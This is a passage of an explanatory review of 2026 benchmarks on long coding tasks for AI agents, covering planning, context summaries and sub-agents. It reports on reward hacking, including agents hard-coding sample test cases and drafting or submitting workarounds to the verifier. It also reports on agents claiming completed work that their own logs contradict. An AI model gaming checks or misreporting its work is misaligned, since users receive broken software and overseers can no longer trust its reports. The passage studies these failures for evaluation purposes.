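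In the other experiment, *AgentSWE* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) had coding agents build and improve other agents. It added a prescribed design to the instructions for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, listing the components and how they connect. Over three builds of an agent for translating scientific PDFs, the average score rose from 39.2 to 40.4 out of 100. For an agent that turns documents into slides, it fell from 29.6 to 7.4. This design was general guidance on how to build the agent, whereas LoLBench's file trees came from a finished solution. The experiment covered only two tasks, but the contrast with LoLBench suggests that a plan's structure adds little unless the plan also contains correct information the agent lacks.

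### Assumptions that agents don't check

An agent may also fail to check facts it has access to. In FeatureBench, the most common error from Claude Opus 4.5 was a `NameError`, which Python raises when code uses an undefined name. The model often edited one file without restoring the references it needed from others. It also guessed the attributes of code in other files instead of opening those files. Even if a plan specifies such an edit correctly, the edit can still fail if the executor works from a guess.

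Assumptions can also be wrong from the start or go out of date during the work. Feng and colleagues reviewed 50 failed runs, mostly from Codex and Claude Code. Often the agent made a superficial fix, reran the same command, got the same error and repeated this until it ran out of steps. In other runs, it blamed the code for a problem in the environment and edited unrelated code. In both cases the agent kept its working theory even though the tool results contradicted it. Replanning after a failure doesn't help much if the new plan rests on the same mistake.

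Early mistakes are especially harmful in LongCLI-Bench because later steps often depend on earlier ones. In the Codex and Claude Code runs, between 38% and 52% of attempts completed less than 30% of the required steps. In the usual formula for error accumulation, early and late mistakes are equally fatal, but here an early mistake also prevents the agent from showing whether it could complete the later steps.

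The agents also sometimes broke code that already worked. Depending on the model, 13% to 30% of the Codex and Claude Code runs made at least one existing test fail. More rounds of correction did not always help. Claude Opus 4.6 kept all the existing tests passing in 95% of runs after its second round and 90% after its third, perhaps because the last round made wider changes.

### Tasks that run for hours

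*SWE-Marathon* (Desai, Hu et al., 2026) tests agents on still longer tasks, such as rewriting the server-management system Kubernetes in another programming language or building a working copy of the chat program Slack. The paper estimates that each task would take an expert 40 to 400 hours. SWE-Marathon and FeatureBench both require substantial new code, but they differ in what the agent has to decide for itself.

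| | FeatureBench (February 2026) | SWE-Marathon (June 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 200, all in Python | 20, in several languages |
| How the researchers made them | A program traces which code a feature's tests use and removes it from a working repository | Engineers wrote each task and a reference solution |
| What the agent receives | A description with exact interfaces | The required outcome and, for most tasks, some visible tests |
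| Final check | The repository's tests | Hidden tests, comparisons with existing software, speed limits and, for some tasks, a browser test |
| Average tokens per attempt | About 7.5 million (Claude Code) | 27.2 million |
| Best result | 12.5% (GPT-5.1-Codex) | Below 30% |

In most FeatureBench tasks, the surrounding repository is intact and shows how the missing feature should fit in. This makes planning easier than in LoLBench, where the developers haven't yet adapted the rest of the system. Claude Opus 4.5 still resolved only 11.0% of FeatureBench tasks, compared with 74.4% of SWE-bench Verified. The later CodeSpec experiment reached 14% on FeatureBench with DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

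For SWE-Marathon, Desai and colleagues ran 13 combinations of model and harness five times on each task, for a total of 1,300 runs. The newest models included Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. The median run used 7.6 million tokens and the largest used 877 million. The models generated only about 0.5% of the tokens. The rest were input, mostly earlier material that the harness resent with each call.

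Long software tasks can easily exceed the context window, so the harness has to drop or summarise older material. Chen and colleagues separate three properties that people often confuse: how many steps a task needs, how much text a model can read at once, and whether information survives from one step to the next. A larger context window improves only the second. If a summary leaves out the reason for an earlier decision, the agent may later undo that decision, even with a larger window. A written plan could preserve the reason, but only if the agent records it there and rereads the plan.

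In SWE-Marathon, the harness Terminus 2 summarised its context in 71 of the scored runs, and none of those runs passed, compared with 8.9% of the runs without a summary. If the summarised runs had also had an 8.9% chance of passing, all 71 would fail about once in 750 times. But the harness summarises only when a run gets long, and runs get long when the agent is struggling, so the result doesn't show that the summaries caused the failures.

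Longer runs were generally no more successful. When Desai and colleagues ranked the runs on each task by token use, the fifth with the fewest tokens passed 11.3% of the time and the fifth with the most passed 8.3%. Many long runs repeated actions, and in one the agent made the same tool call 877 times in a row. In Claude Code, the pass rate fell from 41.9% to 3.2% as the longest stretch of identical calls in a run increased. Some repetition is sensible, such as running the same tests after every edit, but between 6% and 18% of tool calls were clearly wasted, for example on rereading the same file or making edits that changed nothing.

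A language model sorted 526 failures from ten of the task families by their main cause. Faulty code accounted for 41.6%, running out of time for 31.4%, attempts to cheat the check for 15.4%, stopping too early for 7.6% and poor checking for 4.0%. The scheme has no category for bad planning, so a failure caused by a bad plan would fall under one of the others. The timeouts are also hard to blame on planning, because the agents didn't know the time limit, which ranged from two to ten hours, and so couldn't decide sensibly when to stop adding features and start testing.

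Stopping early was more common with some agents than others, and accounted for 15% of the failures of GPT-5.5 in Codex. In a more extreme case, Qwen3.6 never submitted anything in the ten AgentSWE (October 2026) tasks that involve editing an existing agent, and typically ended its session right after announcing a plan. OpenAI warned about this behaviour when it told developers not to ask GPT-5.3-Codex for an upfront plan.

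### Weak testing and false reports of success

Desai and colleagues found signs of inadequate checking in 524 of the 526 failures. This count is not very informative, because a thorough enough check would expose almost any failure. AgentSWE offers more specific evidence, because its builders can test their work on a few sample cases before the researchers test it on others.

In the main comparison, five models worked in Codex on 25 tasks. DeepSeek-V4-Pro had the best average for building an agent from scratch, 19.1 out of 100, and tied with GPT-5.5 for the best average on editing existing agents, 31.6. Eleven of the from-scratch builds scored at least 90 on the sample cases but averaged 9.9 on the hidden ones. In one of them, the model had hard-coded the two sample cases. The requirement covered everything in the hidden cases, so a model could have written its own tests for what the sample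 cases left out.

Reading the code was a poor substitute for running it. A language model rated the code of all the from-scratch builds without executing it. Excluding Qwen3.6, builds that scored zero on the hidden cases received an average rating of 44.2, and the others averaged 45.8. When the researchers ran the agents, 58% of the recorded runs failed basic checks, nearly always because the agent crashed or took too long. With an instruction to write more test cases and run the whole agent, the score for PDF translation rose from 39.2 to 48.9, but scores vary so much between builds that this may be chance.

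Feedback was often not enough either. In eight of DeepSeek-V4-Pro's ten editing tasks, the finished agent still violated, on the hidden cases, a requirement that was explicit in the feedback on the sample cases. In those tasks, the planner already had the information it needed but had to turn it into a working change.

Wang and colleagues also compared the builders' final reports with their logs, code and feedback. In six of 42 reports on from-scratch builds, and three of 19 on tasks that involved raising an agent's score, the builder made completion claims that its own records contradicted. All nine reports described the work as finished, and the records contradicted none of the reports in which a builder admitted partial failure. The true rate of mistaken reports may be higher, because a builder that never ran a test has no record to contradict its claim. In 13 of the 33 editing tasks that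 produced a result, the finished agent also reported outcomes that its own logs or data contradicted.

Some agents tried to pass the check without doing the work. In SWE-Marathon, 13.8% of runs included an apparent attempt to do this, such as drafting a way around the verifier, and in 10.2% the agent submitted work that contained one. GPT-5.5 submitted such work in 26.0% of runs, Gemini 3.1 Pro in 22.0% and Claude Opus 4.7 in 0.5%. The benchmark's defences caught all 132 known cases, so none counted as a success. Without these defences, the overall solve rate could have appeared about ten percentage points higher. A language model identified the cases from the logs, so the count excludes any attempts that left no trace there.

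An agent's finished checklist or confident report is weak evidence that it has carried out its plan. A useful final step has to test independently whether the software meets the requirement, and the agent should not be able to change that test.

### Dividing the work among sub-agents

A planner can also give parts of a long task to other agents that work at the same time. In *When Sub-Agents Work in Parallel*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this in October 2026 with Codex (GPT-5.4), Claude Code (Opus 5) and Kimi Code (Kimi K3). In each product, a main agent can decide during the task whether to start sub-agents and what work to give them. They ran each of 354 tasks with and without this feature, using the same model, prompt and time limit.

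| Tasks passed (%), with / without sub-agents | Codex | Claude Code | Kimi Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, 100 single issues | 71.0 / 71.0 | 59.0 / 83.0 | 59.0 / 77.0 |
| RepoZero, 150 rewrites in another language | 40.7 / 40.0 | 26.7 / 42.7 | 38.7 / 37.3 |
| NL2Repo-Bench, 26 new repositories | 57.7 / 34.6 | 65.4 / 57.7 | 46.2 / 57.7 |
| ProgramBench, 50 rebuilt programs | 0.0 / 0.0 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 0.0 / 0.0 |

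Across all tasks, sub-agents changed the success rate by between −11.9 and +2.3 points, depending on the product, and token use rose by a factor of 1.41 to 3.31. Sub-agents did not help on the single issues, where there is little work to divide. The clearest gain in the table is on new repositories, where Codex went from completing 9 of 26 tasks to completing 15. Li and colleagues also report better test results on 28 tasks sampled from LoopsBench, a benchmark of long projects whose parts depend on one another.

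In principle, dividing the work should at least save time. Suppose the main agent needs *s* minutes to prepare, the parts take *w*₁, …, *w*ₖ minutes, and combining and testing them takes *m* minutes. If one agent does everything, the total is

*s* + (*w*₁ + … + *w*ₖ) + *m*.

With one sub-agent per part, it is

*s*′ + max(*w*₁, …, *w*ₖ) + *m*′,

where *s*′ and *m*′ include the extra work of writing instructions and merging the results. Parallel work is faster only if this extra work takes less time than the overlap saves. Twenty independent parts of five minutes each would leave 95 minutes for it, but two parts that constantly affect each other might leave none.

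Runs with sub-agents took longer in 11 of the 12 comparisons in the table. The agents seem to have used running in parallel to do more work rather than to finish sooner. On ProgramBench, Codex ran 497 commands per task with sub-agents and 180 without, in nearly the same time. It passed an average of 58.3% of the tests with sub-agents and 53.5% without. Claude Code ran nine times as many commands with sub-agents, but passed under 2% of the tests either way. Its runs averaged about 39 minutes, so many probably reached the time limit before they had a working program.

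One ProgramBench run shows how a plan for dividing work can fail. Kimi Code had 40 minutes to rebuild seqtk, a command-line program for processing biological sequences. The main agent spent 17.5 minutes on the shared code, which was reasonable because every command needed it. It then assigned 22 commands to 20 sub-agents and waited for all of them, having assumed they could run for two hours.

Two sub-agents reported back, after about five and nine minutes. The main agent did not use their results because it was waiting for the others, and the run reached its deadline with 18 sub-agents unfinished. Five of those had already written code for their commands, but the one responsible for the important `seq` command had not. The program compiled and passed 92 of 440 tests. The division into commands was sensible, but the plan failed because it had the wrong deadline and allowed no testing until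 every part was complete. The main agent could have added each command as it arrived and kept the last few minutes for writing missing commands and testing the whole program.

Li and colleagues examined the logs and found the same kinds of problems elsewhere: poor division of the task, weak control over running sub-agents, missing shared context, and conflicts when several agents changed the same files. Sub-agents helped when they did complementary work, tried alternative solutions, or independently checked and corrected the main agent's code. Alternative attempts and independent checks don't require dividing the task, so they can help an agent with or without a plan. The study kept the time limit equal but not the number of tokens, so a single agent given a second attempt might have achieved some of the same gains.
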